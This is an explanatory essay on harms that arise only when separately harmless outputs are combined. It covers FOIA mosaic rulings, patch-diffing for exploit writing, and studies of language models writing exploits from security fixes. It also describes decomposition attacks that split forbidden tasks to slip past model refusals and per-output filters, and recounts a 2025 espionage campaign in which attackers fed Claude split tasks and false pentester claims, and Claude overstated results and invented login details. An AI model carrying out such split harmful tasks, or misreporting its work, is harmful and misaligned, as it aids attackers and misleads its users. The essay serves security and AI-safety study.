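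In his December 2020 ruling in *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*, Moss ordered the FBI to release the file numbers on 36 pages. He let it withhold those on five other pages because their codes might reveal intelligence sources or methods. The plaintiffs had objected that a code reveals nothing to someone who doesn't know what it stands for. Moss replied that the FBI could withhold individual pieces of information that could be revealing when combined. He also declared the 25-year policy unlawful but declined to issue an injunction against it.

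### Can the doctrine justify withholding anything?

Moss acknowledged in 2017 that, at one level, the mosaic theory has almost no limit, because nearly anything a law enforcement agency does could be a tiny piece of some picture. The legal scholar David Pozen made a similar objection in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but argued that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could disprove. He found that they had relied on it more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001 and wanted judges to examine their claims more closely.

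Requesters already struggle to show that a record isn't the missing piece, and the agency may refuse to name the other pieces by arguing that naming them would also be dangerous. If the agency releases the record and nothing bad happens, it can still say that the adversary hasn't found the missing piece yet.

The usual reply is that agencies know far more than judges about what adversaries are looking for. The court in the Army case held that agencies' statements about classification deserve "the utmost deference". The exemption that the FBI used is also easy to meet, since the bureau had to show only how releasing the slips might logically create a risk that someone would evade the law.

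Moss's rulings suggest that courts can still set some limits on the doctrine. The FBI won when it identified 42 sets of records and explained which other requests made them sensitive. It lost when it tried to withhold 25 years of slips, and again when it described the dangers of file numbers in general without discussing the ones in dispute. But these limits are weaker than they look, because Shapiro could not challenge some of the FBI's evidence, which was in declarations that only the judge could read in full.

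Two mismatched copies are an easier problem than a mosaic because the agency doesn't have to guess what an adversary may have collected. The other piece is a document that the government holds or has released.

### Keeping the copies consistent

In July 2019, the FBI released two versions of the same search slips in the Shapiro case. In 19 places, one version hid a file number that the other showed, and in four places the reverse was true. Shapiro's side complained that journalists would have to paste the copies together or confuse their readers by publishing both. Moss had already ordered the release of the disputed numbers, so he didn't decide whether the mismatch alone would have required it. But he told the FBI to put everything it disclosed from a record into a single version.

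To protect a secret, an agency has to find duplicates before it releases the first copy, because a reader can combine two differently redacted versions once both are public. Software can match identical files almost instantly, and it can find near-duplicates by looking for long runs of the same words. The agency can then give each group of copies to one reviewer and publish one version. The Epstein presentation would then have had one set of redactions instead of six.

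Matching whole documents misses passages that one document quotes from another. Email threads repeat earlier messages, and reports copy paragraphs from other reports. The National Security Archive's collection includes an intelligence estimate and a State Department memo that reproduces part of the estimate in redacted form. A reviewer who checked only for other copies of the memo would have missed the estimate.

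An agency therefore needs to record one decision for each passage, with the reason for it, and show that decision to everyone who later reviews the same words. This would have alerted the White House official who reviewed one message twice to the earlier decision. It would work best if all agencies shared one register, but that register would amount to an index of the government's secrets and would tempt spies. The register could also spread one reviewer's mistake to every version.

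Agencies sometimes need to change their redaction decisions. The Obama administration's 2009 release of a report on CIA interrogations revealed much more than the Bush administration's 2008 version. An agency can allow for such changes with a rule that a later release may show more than an earlier one but shouldn't hide anything the earlier one showed. This rule would have prevented a later release from hiding Pinochet's favourite drink after an earlier one had shown it.

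A per-output classifier can help with consistency. Software with fixed settings treats two identical passages the same way, even if it examines them separately. It may still treat them differently if it also considers the surrounding text, since a different heading or covering note could push a borderline passage over the threshold. Wellerstein mentions an older solution, in which officials sometimes left sensitive numbers out of nuclear documents from the start and kept them on a separate sheet in a safe, so no copy of the main document contained them.

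The rule against hiding more in later releases needs an exception for serious mistakes, such as exposing a victim's name. By 2 February 2026 the Justice Department had withdrawn several thousand Epstein documents and other files. When a victim reported a problem, the department aimed to take the document down promptly and repost a redacted version, ideally within 24 to 36 hours. This was worth doing because it reduced the number of people who would come across the name by chance.

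The department couldn't take back copies that people had already downloaded. Anyone who kept the old version of a file can compare it with the replacement and see exactly which words the department later redacted.

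## Software before and after a security fix

Software developers also replace faulty releases with corrected ones, and anyone who has both can see what changed. But a developer wants the correction to spread as widely as possible, because every machine running the old version has a weakness that attackers could use.

Suppose a railway's ticket machines multiply the fare by whatever number of tickets a customer enters. Nobody thought of negative numbers, so a machine pays out the price of three tickets to anyone who orders minus three. The railway adds a line to the program that rejects any number below one. The new version is safe, and the added line looks like the thousands of other routine checks in it. Nothing in the old version shows where a check is missing. But a thief who compares the two versions can find the added line and learn from it what flaw remains in machines still running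 the old one.

This is harm by comparison, although the old program reveals more on its own than an old payroll total does. The program contains the whole flaw, so a patient expert could find it without seeing the fix. The comparison mainly saves work, because the expert can read a few changed lines instead of the whole program. It therefore helps more when the flaw would otherwise be harder to find.

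The danger also ends once every affected machine has the security fix, or *patch*. Until then, attackers can exploit the *patch gap*, the time between a patch's publication and its installation. Security specialists call a publicly known flaw an *N-day* and one that the developer doesn't yet know about a *zero-day*.

The gap can be long even when everyone involved is trying to help. Linux developers first publish a fix in the main version of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Other people then adapt it for older versions and for products such as Android. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Patch-to-PoC* that this often takes dozens of days, and that some fixes take more than half a year because people overlook them.

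Checking each version separately would not prevent the harm. A filter would correctly pass the railway's new program, because it is safer than the old one. A reviewer who compared the two and noticed the danger still couldn't block the repair without leaving every machine exposed. The payroll firm could have protected the salary by withholding either total, but the railway can't withhold either version, because its machines already run the old one and need the new one.

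### The first automated exploits

An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. By 2008, people were already writing exploits by manually comparing software before and after a patch. That year, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, gave the first public demonstration that a computer could do part of the work.

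Their software compared the old and new versions of five Microsoft programs and found an input that made each old version misbehave. This usually took a few minutes, and less than 30 seconds in the fastest case. The software handled only flaws like the ticket machine's, where a program accepts something it should reject and the fix adds the missing check. None of the researchers' three methods worked on all five programs.

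At the time, it took about a day for 80% of the computers that used Windows Update to check for a new patch. Brumley and colleagues concluded that attackers who received a patch early could break into a large share of the other machines before their owners could install it.

Bambenek (2008), in *The Patch Window is Gone*, presented the result as the latest step in a long decline in the time defenders have to act. Errata Security, in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), objected that a working attack takes many steps and that the software automated only one of them, in certain cases. The objection was fair, because Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit. Several of their exploits at first only crashed the program, while an attacker usually wants to take control of it.

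### Anthropic's test of 39 fixes

Exploit writing stayed slow for more than a decade. In 2020, the security firm Mandiant analysed 25 N-days and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which Xiao, Abbott and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2026, cites this figure as background to a test of how much language models have sped up the work. The test used Anthropic's own models.

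The experiment began with 18 fixes to the engine that runs websites' code in Firefox. Firefox should be a good case for defenders, because it downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart it. But its source code is public, and the fixes appeared there a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Six models each made three attempts at each fix. They received the changed lines, the name of the component, a severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They had no internet access and no written report of the flaw.

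A model first had to crash the old version without crashing the repaired one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. Its code then counted as a working exploit only if it read a random secret from a file that a website's code can't normally reach, and failed on the repaired version.

The researchers also tested the models on 21 fixes to the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a comparison of the two versions and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. To count as working, an exploit had to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The researchers reran each exploit on a fresh machine and had a language model check for cheating.

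Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, did best on both sets:

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it used to crash the old version | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by the next best model | 2 | 0 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. The 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in model usage. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

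Updates reach machines much more slowly than this. An attacker who started when the first Firefox fix became public would have had an exploit about 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired browser. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the patch.

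The results also cast doubt on the ratings that help organisations decide which fixes to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of them and gained full control with one rated unlikely.

An attacker would face obstacles that the test left out. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with such work. The day after the study came out, the company released a comparable model, Fable 5, to the public with its safeguards on (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The Firefox tests used only the engine, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences. The Windows exploits start from an account on the machine, so an attacker would first need another way in. Finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding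 detection also take time.

The reported times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. For more than half of the fixes, Mythos Preview produced no exploit, but an attacker may need only one. A bigger limitation is that no model tried to attack the old versions without seeing the new ones, so the test can't show how much of the success came from the comparison rather than from the models' general skill at finding flaws.

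### Other models and real attacks

Other companies' models can do at least part of the same work. Pu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, 100 fixes for Linux kernel flaws that people had already shown to be exploitable. In a single run, the model crashed the unrepaired kernel for 56 of them. The average attempt, including failures, cost about $4 and took 19 minutes. A crash is only a step towards an exploit, but the model was older than Mythos Preview.

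Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Anthropic's test with newer models. These models would probably do better, since Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has improved at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Attackers have also automated this comparison with a system, described by Google in November 2026, that continually compares widely used software before and after patches. When a fix appears, the system writes an exploit and runs it without a person directing each step. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that stolen data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google didn't disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous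 attacks'*).

Many automated attempts fail. The developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto writes that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably generated them.

Safeguards on the leading commercial models don't stop every attacker either. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes an August attack on print-management software with two flaws that had become public four days earlier. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, which broke into the first victim within four hours. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The attacker used a cheap model that anyone can download, so no company could filter its answers.

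Attackers were getting faster before such tools existed. Ezra and Zhang cite Mandiant's figures, in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. By 2025 the first attack came, on average, seven days before disclosure. Many attackers were therefore using flaws nobody had announced yet, and closing the patch gap would do little to stop them.

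### Delivering fixes faster

Mozilla recently moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one. People whose software updates itself gain the most from such changes, with almost no effort. Organisations that test updates before installing them have to test more often or take more risks.

A hurried update can itself cause serious damage. In November 2026, problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US agencies appeared to stem from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, add that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI tools have found, and that the rush can cause glitches. A gradual rollout limits such damage because the developer can stop a bad update before it reaches every machine. It also spreads out the demand on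 the developer's servers.

Brumley and colleagues considered having computers pass updates to one another, so that everyone receives a patch at about the same time. Attackers who get the patch first would then lose their head start. This would not help offline machines, and the researchers were unsure whether it would be fast enough even for online ones.

Many updates then do not take effect until somebody restarts the machine. Microsoft can install some urgent fixes without a restart, which helps servers that have to run day and night. On the Autopatch schedule, however, this would shorten the wait from 11 days to 7, while the attacker needs only hours.

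### Hiding the change until people have it

A developer could also send out the fix encrypted and publish the key once most machines have the file. Until then, the file would be useless to attackers. The key is short enough to reach every connected machine almost at once, so attackers and defenders would see the change at the same moment. A machine that installed the fix immediately would be protected before even a very fast attacker could exploit the flaw.

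Brumley and colleagues, who proposed this in 2008, acknowledged that offline machines would still get the fix late and that everyone would wait longer for a fix that already existed. The wait is dangerous if somebody is already using the flaw. Such attacks have become more common. Google counted 22 zero-days under attack in August 2026, according to Otto, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Organisations that test updates would also lose out, because they couldn't start testing until attackers could read the fix too. And the method doesn't suit open-source projects that write their fixes in public.

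Such projects can instead make a *quiet fix*, a change to the public code with no mention of security. An attacker then has to work out which of many changes fixes a security flaw. Anthropic's test skipped this step by giving the models only security fixes. But if a model can investigate a change for a few dollars, as Pu and colleagues' figures suggest, an attacker can afford to follow many false leads. Quiet fixes also mislead defenders, because administrators don't learn that an update is urgent, and people who adapt Linux fixes for other products are more likely to overlook a quiet one.

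Developers who keep their source code private can hide a fix among many meaningless changes. Brumley and colleagues expected this to defeat their own software, but perhaps not a tool that compares what the two versions of a program do instead of how their instructions are written. Disguising the code can also slow the program down for every user.

Flaws are also becoming harder to keep secret before the fix comes out. People who find a flaw often report it privately and give the developer a deadline, after which they publish. Open-source projects also use *embargoes*, under which a small group prepares a fix before anyone announces the problem. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who had only a rough idea of one unannounced flaw. The developer's AI agents found an exploit for it, and an attacker with the same hint could have used one well before the public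 patch. Word of the two PHP flaws also leaked early, and Ezra and Zhang write that attackers were trying to use them 12 hours before the fix.

Shorter deadlines and embargoes leave less time for leaks and put pressure on slow developers. They benefit users who install updates promptly. However, volunteers who run a small project may have to publish a hasty fix, or the flaw may become public with no fix. Manufacturers that build the software into their own devices also get less time to prepare. Withholding the description of a flaw when publishing its fix probably gains little now, since the models in the Firefox tests worked without a description.

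If a model can find a flaw from a rumour alone, hiding the fix protects users less than it used to. Installing the fix quickly still helps, however the attacker found the flaw.

### Fewer flaws, and devices that never get the fix

Xiao and colleagues argue that writing software with fewer flaws would be a more lasting remedy than faster patching. Many serious flaws let an attacker read or overwrite memory that should be off limits. Programming languages such as Rust prevent most such mistakes, and some hardware protections make the rest much harder to exploit. If a flaw never existed, there is no fixed version for anyone to compare with the old one. People who rarely install updates benefit as much as everyone else, as long as they have the new software.

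Developers bear most of the burden, because rewriting a large program is slow and can introduce new mistakes. Safer languages also don't prevent other kinds of flaws. For example, a ticketing program written in Rust can still pay out money on an order for minus three tickets if its developer forgets to reject negative quantities.

Devices already in use are harder to protect. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which often have fixed maintenance dates or software that only the manufacturer can change. The WannaCry attack in 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and it still disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The exploit had leaked from the US National Security Agency, so the attackers didn't need to compare versions, and a longer embargo on the fix would have left more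 machines exposed. According to Ezra and Zhang, attackers in autumn 2026 hit supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer receive updates and whose weaknesses had been public for months.

A security fix can leave the owner of an unsupported device worse off. Suppose a manufacturer repairs its current controller, and an older model that it no longer supports uses the same code. The repair helps attackers find the flaw in the older model, whose owner has no fix to install. Withholding the repair would be worse, because it would leave owners of both models exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently.

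*Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that Dick O'Brien, a researcher at the security company Symantec, urges organisations to look beyond patching and assume that attackers already have an exploit. A supermarket with an old refrigeration controller could, for example, take it off the internet so that an attacker who knows about the flaw can't easily reach it. The supermarket would then have to send someone to check the freezers in person.

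## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

Someone who wants a language model's help with a forbidden task can split the task into requests that are each acceptable alone, then combine the answers. Researchers call this *decomposition*.

A *jailbreak*, by contrast, tricks a model into giving an answer it should have refused, either with a single message or gradually over many turns. A good enough filter could still recognise that answer and block it. With decomposition, the forbidden answer never appears in the conversation, because the user, or another model the user controls, combines the harmless answers somewhere the company can't see.

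A model that is immune to jailbreaks could still contribute to a harmful task that has been split into harmless requests. Its developer also can't treat splitting as suspicious in itself, because honest users constantly split tasks, such as when they write a program one function at a time or plan a holiday over a dozen questions.

### Measuring what the observer learns

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory around this difference. A *security adversary* wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, and either gets it or doesn't. An *inferential adversary* wants to know the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care what the model says along the way. A tester can read the outputs to see whether a security adversary succeeded, but has to measure how much an inferential adversary learned.

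Suppose a museum's chatbot may discuss the collection but must not reveal which of four warehouses holds a certain painting. A thief with no other information gives each warehouse a 25% chance. After a series of permitted answers, the thief is 90% sure of the right one. No answer named the warehouse, so a filter that looked for its name would have blocked nothing.

Glukhov and colleagues measure this with *impermissible information leakage*. If p is the probability that the adversary gave the correct answer beforehand, and p′ is the probability afterwards, then

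leakage = p′ × log₂(p′ / p).

For the thief, this is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.66 bits. A chatbot that named the warehouse would have leaked 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25), or 2 bits, so the permitted answers gave the thief most of the information that a direct answer would have.

The logarithm measures how much the adversary's confidence grew relative to its starting level. Alone, it gives the same value for a rise from 10% to 90% as for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold. But an adversary at 0.9% still doesn't know the answer. Multiplying by p′ corrects for this, so the larger rise counts as 2.85 bits and the smaller one as 0.03. When a forbidden question has several correct answers, such as many working versions of a harmful program, the measure adds up the leakage for all of them.

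This is a form of marginal contribution, because it subtracts what the adversary already knew. A second thief who was 90% sure before the conversation would gain almost nothing from the same answers. The leakage therefore depends on both the conversation and the observer, so a company can't calculate it from the conversation alone.

Glukhov and colleagues tested this idea with public multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They kept 744 that safety filters flagged as unsafe. A small model served as the adversary and sent queries to a much larger model behind several filters. The small model obtained more information through decomposition than through a standard automated jailbreak, even when the larger model had undergone unlearning meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

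Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project, and experts had not judged these questions to be dangerous in themselves. The experiment therefore shows that information got past the filters, but not that anyone could have done harm with it. The experiment also used models from 2024.

### A limit on the total leak

Glukhov and colleagues also propose a guarantee they call *information censorship*. A company chooses a number of interactions, k, and a limit on leakage, ε. The system meets the guarantee if no choice of k questions gives an adversary, on average, more than ε of information about the answer to a forbidden question. This has to hold for every adversary in a set that the company specifies, each of whom starts with different beliefs.

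Checking every possible set of k questions would take far too long. Glukhov and colleagues therefore start with a limit on each single answer and work out how the leaks combine. If ε is now the limit for one answer, their theorem is

total leakage over k answers ≤ kε + D.

D measures how much the answers still depend on one another once the forbidden fact is known. When D is zero, the leaks add up, as privacy losses do, so twenty answers that each leak at most 0.05 bits leak at most 1 bit in total.

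But D can be large, as it is for the random shares of a secret. Each share of the four-digit secret leaks nothing alone, so kε is zero, but the two together leak 4 bits. Anyone who knows the secret can work out one share from the other, so D is 4 bits. The theorem still holds, but limiting what each answer leaks has not protected the secret. Similarly, anyone who knows the salary of the employee who left can work out the April payroll total from the March total.

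D is zero if, for example, every answer follows from the forbidden fact alone. A language model's answers usually depend on many other facts too, so a company can't safely assume this. The guarantee is therefore weakest for combined harms whose individual pieces look most innocent.

### Answering at random

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, an earlier version of the paper by Glukhov, Han and colleagues from 2024, describes one way to meet the limit on each answer. The method is named after randomised response, the coin-toss survey method. For each question, the system gives the model's real answer with probability t, and otherwise returns a blank. The company sets t by dividing the limit ε by the most that any single answer could leak.

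In the museum example, the worst answer names the warehouse and leaks 2 bits. Suppose the museum wants to limit the total leak from 20 questions to 1 bit, and D is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.05 bits on average, so t is 0.05 / 2, or 2.5%, and the chatbot would answer one question in 40. Unlike a database whose refusals give away the secret, a blank reveals nothing, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the question or the answer.

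Honest visitors would also get a blank 39 times out of 40. The museum could apply the coin toss only to questions that bear on the painting's location, but it would need a filter to pick them out, and decomposition succeeds because such questions don't look sensitive.

Glukhov and colleagues proved that any system meeting the limit restricts honest users too, even though a cleverer system might do better than returning blanks. With one exception, described below, a user can learn at most ε plus whatever part of their question would remain open if they knew the forbidden answer. Suppose an insurer asks the museum's chatbot whether the painting is in the warehouse by the river. The forbidden answer would settle that question completely, so the chatbot can tell the insurer very little. The theorem places no such restriction on a visitor who asks about opening hours, because knowing the warehouse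 wouldn't help answer that.

The exception is for answers that make an adversary more confident of something permitted. In the museum's case, such answers would make people more confident of a wrong warehouse, which would do little to help the insurer. The burden therefore falls mainly on people whose legitimate work overlaps with the forbidden subject, such as the chemists whose exam questions triggered Anthropic's earlier filters.

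### Does the comparison with differential privacy hold?

Glukhov and colleagues hope to change AI safety the way differential privacy changed data protection. Their reasoning about the problem is sound, but the proposed solution is much harder to transfer. Privacy researchers once tried to make each record safe by removing names, and found that people could still combine what was left. Companies that check each answer from a language model face the same difficulty.

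A count is still useful after noise is added, but dangerous knowledge has no natural noisy version. A slightly wrong explanation of a chemical process could injure an honest student, while a vague one could still point an adversary in the right direction. Researchers can also collect data on more people so that the same amount of noise matters less, but a language model's developer has no equivalent way to make a partly withheld answer more useful.

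Differential privacy and information censorship also protect different things. Differential privacy is designed to let people learn general facts, but with a language model those facts may be the dangerous part. Information censorship is closer to Dalenius's aim for databases, which is impossible to achieve because attackers may have side information.

Side information causes the same trouble here. Unlike differential privacy, which holds whatever the observer already knows, information censorship holds only for the starting beliefs the company has listed. If an adversary knew everything needed for a harmful task except one ordinary detail, the company would have to withhold that detail from everyone to stop them. If the list covered every conceivable adversary, almost any fact would complete somebody's plan, and the model could say almost nothing. A shorter list would give no guarantee against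 the adversaries it left out.

Even with a fixed list, the company would need to know the most that any of those adversaries could learn from any answer. The corresponding figure for a count is 1, but with a language model, nobody could check every possible question and answer against every adversary's beliefs.

Information censorship also limits only the average leak, which is a weakness when one real answer could help somebody build a weapon. If the coin toss were the museum's only safeguard, a thief could ask outright where the painting is. In 20 attempts, the thief would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one real answer, which would reveal the whole secret. The average leak would still be about 0.8 bits, within the museum's limit of 1 bit. Differential privacy rules out gambles of this kind.

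Testers can still use the leakage formula to compare models or filters by choosing a particular adversary and measuring what it learns. But no company has the information about real adversaries that the guarantee would require.

### Several models, and models that act

An adversary can also combine different models. In Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), one pair of models working together wrote code with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of attempts. Neither model succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts alone. The more capable model produced only acceptable code, so its developer could have checked every output and found nothing to block. Other pairs gained much less from being combined, and all the models tested are now old.

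More recent tests involve *agents*, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced a test called DecompBench, which used 253 harmful tasks in simulated office systems, including financial crime and tampering with records. Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of tasks presented whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the same tasks once split. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

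The six agents fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, but 42.7% to 68.3% of the split ones. When they failed at a split task, it was usually because they made a mistake using the software. Refusals accounted for less than a third of the failures. More capable agents might therefore complete more of these tasks, although GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded less often than the smaller GPT-5 mini, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

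The agents refused few requests, but an agent with perfect judgement and no memory of earlier requests would have done the same if most of the requests were harmless on their own. The researchers cleared each agent's conversation history between requests, to imitate an attacker who uses a new account each time. Three separate safety filters, which also saw each request alone, classed about 97% of the requests as harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 requests agreed with the filters at least 94% of the time.

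### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

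The attackers used software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and Claude never received the full context. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, later told Congress that the group had spread the work over many accounts. He wrote in his testimony, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), that the parts often seemed benign but together formed a malicious pattern.

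The attackers also falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test an organisation's defences. Anthropic describes the whole approach as jailbreaking, so this isn't a pure case of decomposition. Professional testers break into networks with the owner's permission and use many of the same tools. Some of the tasks may have looked acceptable only because Claude had false information about who was asking. Claude wouldn't necessarily have detected the lie even if it had seen all the tasks together, since a genuine test can involve the same series of steps.

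Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, when an automated system raised an alarm that led to a human investigation. In its report, Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack." This suggests that a pattern of activity mattered more than any single request, but Anthropic doesn't specify what set off the alarm. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the rest of the campaign, which required connecting work the attackers had deliberately kept separate, and banned accounts as they identified them.

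At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a chatbot should instantly flag anyone who asks for help finding their own vulnerabilities. Such a rule might have caught these attackers sooner, but it would also flag security staff who ask the same question to protect their own networks.

Outside researchers also doubted Anthropic's account of how independently Claude worked. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion campaign. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that experts thought the company had probably exaggerated Claude's independence and played down the human role, and that some suspected a marketing tactic. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes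 similar disagreement about how autonomous the operation was.

Anthropic's own findings partly support the sceptics. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check what it told them. Graham also testified that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. However, a year later Google described attackers whose system wrote and ran exploits without step-by-step human direction, which makes a high degree of automation easier to believe.

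The amount of human work matters less for decomposition, because a person who handed out the same tasks by hand would also have shown Claude only one piece at a time. Outsiders can't easily check how the attackers divided the work, since that part of the account is based on Anthropic's own records.

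## Can a filter that sees one output ever catch it?

Two people ask a museum's chatbot which nearby streets are off-limits to lorries. One is a delivery driver, and the other is planning to steal a painting and has already collected the rest of the plan from other harmless answers. Their questions and answers are identical, so a per-output classifier gives both exchanges the same score.

The argument that such a filter can't catch combined harm has three premises:

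1. The filter's verdict depends only on the output in view, sometimes along with the request that led to it.
2. Honest people want the same output.
3. Whether the output contributes to harm depends on other outputs, which the filter doesn't see.

If all three are true, the filter stops the thief as often as it turns away the driver. Refusing at random doesn't help, because a filter that refuses 30% of questions about lorries has a 30% chance of stopping the thief but also turns away 30% of drivers. A more accurate classifier wouldn't change this, because the two exchanges are identical.

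Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made an early version of this argument for language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They wrote that a filter can ensure that each text it passes is acceptable, but can't determine what larger whole the text will become part of. Likewise, a filter that sees the April payroll total can't determine whether its reader is an investor checking the firm's costs or a colleague who kept the March figure.

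### What a flag means when harm is rare

Suppose that one request in 100,000 belongs to a harmful project. Out of 100 million requests, 1,000 are then harmful and 99,999,000 are not. If a filter flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises 99,999 false alarms. What a flag is worth depends on how much more often the filter flags harmful requests than harmless ones:

| How much more often the filter flags harmful requests | Harmful requests flagged, out of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
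|---|---|---|---|
| No more often | 1 | 99,999 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 times | 10 | 99,999 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99,999 | About 1 in 100 |

A flag multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio in the first column. When the ratio is 1, a reviewer would do just as well picking requests at random.

Even in the bottom row, 99 out of 100 flagged requests are honest. That filter could still work well for blocking requests, since it stops every harmful one and refuses only one honest request in 1,000. But a single flag would be a poor reason to close somebody's account.

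A ratio of 1,000 is realistic for openly harmful requests. Anthropic's newer weapons filters refused 0.05% of harmless queries, so they would reach that ratio by catching half of the harmful ones. But the pieces of a well-split task belong in or near the top row, however good the filter is at recognising open harm.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made a similar calculation for software that looks for intrusions. He imagined a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intruders. If the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless entry in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false. Axelsson cites research on power station and factory operators suggesting that most would have lost all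 faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

Test results can hide this problem because testers usually include a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic contains. If half of the examples are harmful, a filter with a ratio of 10 will be right for 10 of every 11 requests it flags. *SITO* (2026) tests a commercial text filter in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, and corrects for this by recalculating the share of correct flags for traffic that is 1%, 5% or 10% harmful.

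Harm may be much rarer than that. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a new filter that catches 93.2% of harmful responses when its threshold is set to flag 5% of safe ones. If one response in 100,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 5,400 would be correct. A threshold that flags fewer responses would probably raise that share, but the filter would miss more harmful responses.

### Can filters tell the pieces apart?

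The argument assumes that a harmful project's requests look exactly like honest ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They wrote biology and computer security questions that leading models refuse to answer, and had a small model split them into innocent-looking pieces. It also split questions that leading models answer freely, taken from an existing test. A filter then saw one piece at a time and had to tell whether it came from a question that models refuse or one that they answer.

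The usual score for a filter is the chance that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The filter scored 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised those scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

The pieces therefore differed slightly from honest requests, and a filter could detect some sign of where they came from. But the trained filter had seen examples from the same attacker it faced, and a company could rarely count on having those. The pieces also looked more innocent when the small model split a question into smaller parts.

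In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), a monitor that judged one message at a time caught 78% of split tasks while flagging no more than 10% of harmless conversations. This looks much better than the result of the DecompBench tests, in which filters classed about 97% of the split requests as harmless.

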